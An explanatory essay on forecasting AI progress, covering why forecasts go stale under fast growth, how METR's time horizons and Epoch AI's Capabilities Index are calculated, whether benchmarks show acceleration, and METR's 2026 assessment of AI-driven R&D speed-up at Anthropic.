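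Forecasters may have revised their views too far. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that a similar measurement by OpenAI found only a small increase in the pace of its own progress. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people were changing their minds months late, because the companies had already described how fast they were moving.

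### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

So far, the people who forecast AI best over a year or two don't share a view of the longer term. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Most of those questions were not about AI, so this is a weak test of views about AI in particular.

The 2025 survey provides better evidence. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. Some people with very short timelines did well. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project came 10th of 413 and Kokotajlo came 41st, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. It lists only staff who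 agreed to share their names, so these results can't show how well people with such views do in general.

One reason for the lack of a connection is that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is over how much people can infer from benchmarks about the distance to AGI, and accurate forecasts of the scores can't settle that.

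Forecasts of unlikely events are also slow to test. In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. If this doesn't happen, she will look only slightly worse than someone who gave it 1%. A similar disagreement from the 2022 tournament may remain unresolved until 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written extensively about superintelligence, would affirm by then that AGI exists.

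## Why do forecasts go out of date sooner when change is fast?

Waiting years for a result costs forecasters more when their subject is changing quickly. Suppose a forecaster's dates are six months off. If the capability in question doubles every 12 months, its level will differ from the forecast by a factor of about 1.4. If it doubles every three months, six months is two doublings, and the forecast is off by a factor of four. With a doubling time of d months, an error of e months in the date becomes a factor of 2^(e/d) in capability:

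| Doubling time | 3 months off | 6 months off | 12 months off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |

The doubling time of AI time horizons has moved from the second row of the table to about the third. METR originally estimated it at seven months, while Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a compilation of METR's results, puts it at about 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158 days.

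When progress speeds up, it may become easier to predict when AI will pass a given threshold, but harder to predict what level it will reach by a given date. METR's usual factor-of-two error shifts a predicted date by a year if the doubling time is 12 months, but by only three months if the doubling time is three months.

This works only if the forecaster knows the doubling time, and the same percentage error in the doubling time causes a larger forecast error when growth is fast. Time horizons that double every 104 days grow by a factor of 11 in a year, while those that double every 158 days grow by a factor of 5, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.3. If both doubling times were three times as long, the forecasts would differ by a factor of only 1.3.

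Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026 shows how quickly such errors build up. Less than two months after making it, and after a single new model, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. That is about two doublings, which would take 14 months at the old rate but under nine at the new one.

These factors apply to time horizons, and only loosely to ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks get barely any harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

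### Old information

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters. In the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel and members of the public to forecast the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

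More than four-fifths of the rise that the experts expected over eight months had appeared before they finished answering. It had appeared by March, when METR tested the model, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR also judged that the best models inside AI companies were probably at 3 to 4 hours by mid-March (Metavert), which is about what the experts forecast for December.

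The outdated starting point was enough to halve the forecast. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is METR's old long-run rate. The same rate starting from 3.1 hours on 8 May gives 6.6 hours. (The AI Digest survey for 2025 had a similar problem with its revenue figures.)

Publication delays matter more when growth is fast. METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks, and the Mythos Preview result took roughly seven weeks from test to publication. In seven weeks, something that doubles every year grows by 10%, and something that doubles every 129 days grows by 30%.

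The panel's forecast could still look accurate against METR's published figures. On 6 October the highest 80% figure on METR's page was still Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.7, because METR had added no models since May. Naam describes a way to estimate the missing figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. About five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. In November he found that such estimates were 33 times as long as the real internal tasks that AI completed 80% of the time at OpenAI, and 41 times as long at Google. Those tasks took people about 16 and 9 minutes respectively, so the estimates were roughly nine and six hours. The 80% horizon in late 2026 therefore ranged from minutes to hours, depending on how it was measured.

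### Tests that run out of hard tasks

METR had been short of long tasks since at least December 2025, when its interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon reached 20 hours and 25 minutes. METR thought the top of that range was too high but had too few long tasks to rule out the higher values, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*.

In January METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The improvement lasted three weeks, until Claude Opus 4.6 produced an interval whose top was about five times the estimate. By Cotra's count, the suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's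 *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new suite "nearly saturated".

Mythos Preview was too strong for METR's task suite to measure precisely. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR could say only that the model's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Solving one more or one fewer of those five tasks changes the success rate on them by 20 percentage points, and the many short tasks add almost no information because a strong model nearly always solves them. At the recent rate of progress, going from 8.5 to 55 hours takes more than eleven months, so the measurement could not show whether the model was slightly below the trend or far ahead of it.

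Replacing the tasks is slow. To measure how long a professional takes on a week-long task, METR has to pay one to spend a week on it. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and the other times were estimates. To keep up with the trend, the longest tasks would have to double in length about every four months.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the alarm about a broken test was overdone, because METR's tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement if one requires 80% or 95% success instead of 50%. He is right, but at 80% that room won't last long. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was between five and six times shorter than its 50% horizon, a gap of about 2.5 doublings, or less than eleven months at the recent rate. Stricter thresholds are also harder to measure. At 99%, METR says it would need many more tasks, most of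 them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

### Questions that lose their meaning

When AI saturates a benchmark, forecasts about it also stop being useful. At the start of 2026, Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Within months, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Anyone who had asked in January whether AI would pass 50% by 2028 would have had an answer within months and learned almost nothing from the rest of the forecasting period. Fable 5's score is for a second version of that tier, so the two scores may not be for the same problems.

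A forecast can also go out of date because the measure it uses is revised under the same name. When METR introduced new tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In its April update, the AI Futures Project cited the switch to METR's new version as one reason it moved its forecast dates earlier.

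The categories used in a forecast can also disappear. The AI Digest survey included a question about OpenAI's rating for "autonomy". By June 2026, METR was judging a new OpenAI model against a threshold for "AI Self-Improvement", from the second version of OpenAI's framework. Someone scoring a longer-range forecast of the autonomy rating would have to decide whether the two categories are close enough to compare.

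Cotra suspects that the time horizon will stop making sense for very long tasks. Several people can usefully share a month-long project, though not an hour of debugging, and nearly every project that would take one person years consists of smaller parts. METR already counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, an AI system that reliably does 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing others. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly could take two months. But if it works even partly, a forecast that AI will reach a horizon of 125 years by some date is hard to interpret.

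### Few data points and little feedback

Farmer and Lafond found that longer records make for better trend lines. After a structural break, though, only the newest data describe the new process, and there are few of them. METR's January figures give three different doubling times, depending on where the data start. The last column applies each to Opus 4.5's horizon, which METR then put at 5.3 hours:

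| Data since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | ×3.6 | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | ×6.9 | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | ×17 | about 90 hours |

The last row is the better choice if AI development changed in 2024, though it rests on the fewest models, and the first is better if nothing changed. There are too few data to tell which is true, and the forecasts differ by a factor of almost five after only one year. Epoch AI had a similar difficulty with WeirdML, the one measure on which it found no acceleration. It had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

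When a forecast relies on few data points, a single model can change it substantially. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's ECI score, estimated a doubling time of between 0.7 and 1.6 months and a time horizon of 87 hours. The upper end of METR's interval for the model's time horizon was 55 hours. METR doesn't trust its measurements in that range, so this is only moderate evidence that the 87-hour estimate was too high.

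Forecasters also get less feedback for each unit of change. Someone who makes forecasts every January and checks them in December learns from their mistakes after one doubling if the doubling time is a year, but after almost three if it is 129 days. Testers can't keep up either. METR's page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

### What forecasters can do about it

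The simplest remedy is to forecast less far ahead. When the doubling time is four months, a three-month forecast covers as much change as a nine-month forecast does when the doubling time is a year, and the results arrive sooner. Cotra got some of this benefit by revisiting her annual forecasts in March and August. But at a four-month doubling time, time horizons grow by a factor of only 1.7 in three months, which is within METR's usual error, so nobody could score such a forecast reliably. Short forecasts are also little help to someone deciding today on a power station that will open in 2031.

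Forecasters can also be asked the same question again. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, LEAP's members estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 8 is a "technology of the century" like electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because these were the same people, a change in the panel's membership can't explain the rise. Asking again updates old answers, but it doesn't add information that nobody on the panel has. If the institute had repeated its time-horizon question in the first week of May, forecasters would still have started from the figure of 1.5 hours.

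Harder tests deal with the ceiling directly. On 20 November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Epoch AI tried six models on its own office's work, and none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

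Tests like these leave models plenty of room to improve, but people have to judge the results, which is slow. New tests also make it harder to compare new models with older ones. In January METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer available, and forecasters can't include a model in the new trend if nobody can test it.

METR has also tried a measure with no maximum score. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI system and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value than the expert on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. A stronger model can always score higher, so the measure should stay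 useful longer than a set of pass-or-fail tasks. Its weak point is the estimated cost of human work, about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. METR based that figure on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates, and considers it very uncertain.

Agreeing on indicators in advance stops people from later choosing whichever measure suits their argument. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that governments should require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. On one of OpenAI's own indicators, its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. A monthly series like this lets outsiders learn sooner what is happening inside a company. It is less useful if the company changes its method, as OpenAI did between September and November, or if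 staff give the agents harder work as the agents improve.

Conditional forecasts separate whether something will happen from when. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. If the panel does agree by then, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the medians gives a rough 40% chance of AGI by 2050. If the forecasts later change, readers can see whether the experts changed their minds about if AGI will come or only about when. A panel vote also doesn't require any benchmark to stay in use, although the result will depend on who is on the panel. If AGI never comes, nobody will be able to score the conditional dates.

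People who have to act on such forecasts can prepare for more than one date. thezvi thinks a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence won't arrive in 2027, or if it assumes superintelligence will arrive then and has no fallback.

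## Do benchmarks show AI progress speeding up?

How soon people should plan for advanced AI to arrive depends partly on whether AI progress is speeding up. Most of the evidence comes from two measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both rose faster after about 2024 than before. It is less clear that they are still accelerating, or that the change extends beyond mathematics and programming.

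### How METR calculates a time horizon

Second Thoughts explains that METR combined three sets of tasks because no existing set was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. The shortest 66 tasks are single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Most of the tasks that take between a minute and 16 hours come from a collection called HCAST. The rest come from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

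When several people complete the same task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If two people need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. One very slow person therefore counts for less. Each AI system then gets six attempts at every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

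Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the system's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, t/h is 1 and the chance of success is 50%, whatever the value of β. If h is two hours and β is 1, the system has an 80% chance on half-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is half an hour. Its chance is 67% on one-hour tasks, 33% on four-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks.

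Since h and β determine the whole curve, the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. A system that gets better at very long tasks has a flatter curve, which can lower its 80% horizon even if it is no worse at short tasks. One of the original paper's main authors makes this point in METR's notes on the limits of the method.

### How Epoch AI calculates the ECI

The ECI relies on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Examiners can use it to compare two students who never took the same exam, provided that enough other students took both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, used the method to join about 40 benchmarks and put about 200 models on one scale. The ECI is the continuously updated version. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

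expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the further its capability rises above the difficulty, the closer its score should get to 100%. The slope determines how quickly this happens. For example, WeirdML (unusual machine learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4 but very different slopes:

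| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change to the calculation that gives better-justified uncertainty ranges.

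The ECI's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, neither a score nor a yearly gain means anything alone, but a change in the yearly gain indicates faster or slower progress. About five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a straight-line rise in the ECI matches a constant doubling time. By these measures, progress accelerates when the ECI line gets steeper or the doubling time gets shorter.

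### What METR's doubling times imply

Over two years, the differences between the three doubling times in METR's January 2026 revision become very large. The last column starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours and counts 167 working hours to the month:

| Data since | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | ×13 | 70 hours (under half a month) |
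| 2023 | 131 days | ×48 | 250 hours (a month and a half) |
| 2024 | 89 days | ×290 | almost 1,600 hours (nine months) |

The acceleration also appeared with the old tasks, for which METR had found doubling times of 196, 165 and 109 days over the same three periods. The speed-up looks larger with the new tasks, which METR thinks is probably because they differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. With the new tasks, the 95% interval for the period since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the long-run rate.

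The 89-day figure partly reflects where the line starts. Progress was slow just before 2024. GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o, released 14 months later, had one of 5 or 6 minutes, which is less than one doubling. A line starting in 2024 begins at the end of this lull and includes the recovery from it. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, a period that includes the lull, the horizon doubled about every 150 days, which is still faster than every 196 days but much slower than every 89.

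Results from the next models did not show which rate was right. Mythos Preview came about four and a half months after Opus 4.5. Over that period, Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours would have grown to roughly 9, 11 or 15 hours, depending on which of the three doubling times was used. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview agrees best with the fastest rate, but its interval begins at 8.5 hours, so it doesn't rule out the slowest. After that, the best models were too strong for METR's tasks to measure.

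### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration by comparing how well eight curves fit four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. One curve was a single straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress, and another had separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models. A third was a line that could bend once, at whatever date best fit the data. The other five curved upwards, ranging from one that steepened only slightly to a hyperbola, which reached infinity at a finite date.

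A curve with more adjustable parts nearly always fits old data better, even if it is useless for prediction. To avoid favoring such curves, Epoch AI used a kind of hindcast called cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors in predicting later models. Then it added one more model to the data, refitted all the curves and repeated the comparison, until it had used the whole record. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. It also checked whether leaving out any single model would change which curve ranked first.

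The two separate lines predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level than the earlier trend implied and improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, the single straight line predicted best.

This is good evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't show that progress is still speeding up. Two straight lines describe a rate that rises once and then stays constant, while a hyperbola describes one that keeps rising without limit. Epoch AI found that several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so its test can't distinguish a single speed-up from a continuing one. The two-line model also benefited somewhat from hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known that reasoning models were coming and needed a separate line.

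The three measures that show a speedup are less independent than they look, because they involve many of the same models and concentrate on programming and mathematics. WeirdML allows only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, and AI companies have not focused their recent training on working under those limits. This may help explain why its result differed.

Detecting the next change should take less time, at least in theory. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. But they simulated a single, sudden change, and a gradual acceleration would be harder to detect.

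### The case for a stall

While these measures were speeding up, many people thought AI progress was slowing. The best-known version of the claim, from late 2024, was that pretraining had hit a wall. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. People worried that bigger models and more text were bringing smaller and smaller gains.

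There had been a real lull. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. But Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes the irony that Epoch AI dates the faster ECI trend from early 2024. Even if the claim about pretraining was correct, it could have been a poor guide to AI progress, because reasoning gave developers another way to improve their models.

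Later models make even the narrower claim doubtful. Mythos Preview was clearly more capable than its predecessor and cost about five times as much to use, from which Todd infers that it was about five times larger. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the UK AI Security Institute put the model's time horizon without written reasoning at 30 minutes, on mathematics alone. This is hard to explain if all recent gains came from letting models think for longer. It doesn't prove that pretraining is responsible, since other kinds of training can also improve a model's immediate answers.

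A better argument for a slowdown is that progress did speed up, but for reasons that can't last. One reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If a company uses 1% of its training compute for this, a tenfold increase raises its total by only 9%. If it uses half, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Inference, which means running a finished model, has a similar limit, because a model that writes ten times as much before answering costs roughly ten times as much per answer. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that inference accounts for most of the recent gains. Some forecasters therefore expected the doubling time to return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute.

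The ECI allows a rough check of this forecast. At five points per doubling, 13 months of progress would add about 10 points with a doubling time of 196 days, 15 with 131 days, and 22 with 89 days. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. According to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 a little over a year later. That 16-point gain is close to what a 131-day doubling time would produce. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model.

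By the autumn of 2026, progress on this index had not returned to the slow trend, but it had not clearly accelerated further either. The conversion from points to doublings is crude and the scores are uncertain by a few points, so the check could miss a modest change in either direction. It also doesn't cover 2027, and it includes only public models. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress looks less like an acceleration in public models than in the models companies keep to themselves.

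Mythos Preview looked like a break in the trend when it appeared in April. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance or an unusually large increase in training compute, which would bring future gains forward without raising the long-run rate. Outside estimates gave the model an ECI of about 161, in line with the existing trend. GPT-6 Astra scored about five points higher roughly five months later, which fits Todd's view better than it fits a lasting acceleration.

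Marcus doubts that the trend will last for a different reason. He thinks much of the recent improvement comes from tools added to language models, such as programs that run and check code, and not from larger models. WeirdML gives his view some support, because models had no outside tools there and progress did not speed up. GPT-6 Astra's results without written reasoning are evidence against it, because they show that the model itself had improved a lot. Even if the gains come from tools, they are just as real for people who use AI, although they might run out sooner.

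### Capability has no natural unit

Any claim that AI progress is speeding up assumes that equal gains on a measure are equal improvements in capability. This isn't true of exam marks, because the last ten may be much harder to earn than the first ten. Nobody has found a unit of AI capability that represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale.

METR's own results show that the apparent pace of progress depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. A comment on *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, gives the scores of three models on METR's original tasks as 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. Measured by score, the improvement looks small and steady. But Opus 4.5's time horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. A METR employee explained in the same discussion that the task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale.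 Each extra slice of tasks solved therefore multiplies a model's horizon instead of adding a fixed number of minutes.

The ECI has a similar problem. Its logistic formula determines how large a gain in capability a given rise in ECI score represents, and a different formula could fit the benchmark results about as well while spacing the models differently. Epoch AI says that going from 100 to 110 is "in theory" as impressive as going from 140 to 150.

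This objection is stronger against a gradual acceleration than a sudden one. Smoothly stretching the scale can turn a curve that bends gently upward into a straight line, but it can't remove a sharp corner. If the rate of progress really jumped in 2024, the jump would show up in any reasonable unit.

But a corner can also come from the tasks. Fithian found that tasks get barely any harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. The best models crossed most of that range in 2024, so a steady improvement in ability would have looked like an acceleration. This can explain only part of the acceleration, because progress was also fast on tasks well beyond that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, already had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, which is one doubling every 113 days. The ECI may also have a corner that comes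 from its tasks, if the benchmarks added after 2024 concentrate on the kind of reasoning that newer models do best.

Time horizons could also start growing faster without any change in the pace of research. An AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be too long for it, and a horizon of a few hours can't become infinite in a finite time by doubling at a constant rate. Todd suggests that growth could speed up because the planning and error correction needed for tasks of several weeks might also be enough for tasks of several months. A reader replied that junior programmers who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily lead a large project for years. That is a good point about people, but no measurements yet show whether it applies to AI.

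### Too few long tasks and too few human times

*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's original tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. Such a small sample can distort the curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed all six tasks between two and four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, so a company that trained its models on such contests could raise their horizons a lot, perhaps without intending to.

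The author also suspected that the logistic curve itself produced the exponential trend. The METR employee tried a different curve, and the trend was still exponential. Another commenter assumed no specific curve and got a similar trend with wider uncertainty intervals. The long-run growth is therefore fairly certain, but the speed in any single year is much less so.

That makes the shortage of human completion times a more serious problem for measuring acceleration than for measuring the overall trend. Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, has warned that a systematic error in the estimated times for long tasks could make the group misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. If, in an extreme case, the estimates were double the true times and Opus 4.5's true horizon was half the published one, the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would contain 1.4 doublings instead of 2.4. That is one about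 every 190 days, which is the old rate. The same error would remove one doubling from the more than twelve since 2019.

Other criticisms of the human times matter less for measuring the speed of progress. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a very small, biased sample of people, drawn largely from its peers. METR agrees that its testers are probably slower than people who already know a project. If every time were three times too long, every model's horizon would shrink by a factor of three, but the doubling time would stay the same. Such errors change what "a 12-hour horizon" means in practice, but they affect the evidence for acceleration only if they are larger for long tasks than for short ones.

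To reduce the cost of timing people, *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) infers how long a task would take them from how AI models perform on it, using the same kind of statistics as the ECI. The method still needs some human times to anchor the scale, so it can't replace measurements on tasks longer than any that people have done.

### Fields where answers are easy to check

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer immediately. Reinforcement learning works well in these fields because a model can train on millions of problems without a person marking them. AI companies have also prioritised these fields. Epoch AI warns that its results may not apply to work that is harder to check.

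Benchmarks, like training, need checkable answers, so they tend to leave out the work on which AI may be improving more slowly. Timothy Lee writes that real tasks often depend on other people, that their goals can change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. METR found that AI performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. It also found exponential growth in several other fields, from different starting levels, but steady exponential growth does not mean that progress is speeding up.

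Two of Epoch AI's newer tests suggest what the indices could be missing. EBR-bench has models play a complex board game repeatedly to see whether they learn from their mistakes, and by July 2026 there was little sign that they did. Hong reports that the two models at the top of the ECI were among the models that failed Epoch AI's trial on work from its own office. Neither result gives a rate of progress, because both tests are too new to have results for older models. Epoch AI would like to add more subjects to its study of acceleration, but few benchmarks outside programming and mathematics cover enough generations of models to show a change in speed.

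## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI researchers spend much of their time on programming and mathematics, so faster progress in these fields could also speed up AI research. Public benchmark scores can show that models are improving faster, but not whether AI is the cause. Identifying the cause requires information that companies usually keep private, such as how much computing power they used and what their staff did with AI. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic showed METR a large amount of this information, and METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Google DeepMind measured its own progress and found no significant change.

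### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, and surveys of Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

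The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After considering the other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

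Unreleased models raised METR's estimate. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These three are at the end of a short series, where a few strong results can make the trend line considerably steeper.

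The estimate also depends on the method, and reasonable alternatives gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4 (Bot Mutiny). METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's progress since then. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

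METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the speed-up. If a fair estimate of the old rate were a quarter higher, the speed-up would shrink from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR could also have overestimated the acceleration because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. But the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

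### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute was already growing before October 2025, and multiplying it by the same factor every year should raise an index like the AECI by roughly the same amount every year. To double the yearly gain through compute alone, a company that had been multiplying its compute by 4.5 a year would have to start multiplying it by about 20. METR had Anthropic's compute records and could check for such a change.

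This weakens Todd's earlier view that an unusually large increase in compute had probably brought future gains forward in Claude Mythos Preview. That could still be true of that model, but it doesn't explain the whole year's gains.

METR had expected research to face diminishing returns, where each improvement takes more effort than the last, so it considered a large acceleration surprising unless some input had grown a lot. Compute had already been ruled out, but Anthropic's use of AI had grown enormously, and staff described large benefits from it in interviews and surveys. METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

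The 80% figure is much less certain than the finding about compute, because METR could check compute against records, but there is no record of how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI. Arguing by elimination works only if the list includes every important cause. If a few researchers had found an unusually good training method on their own, progress would have sped up at the same time as the whole company was using more AI.

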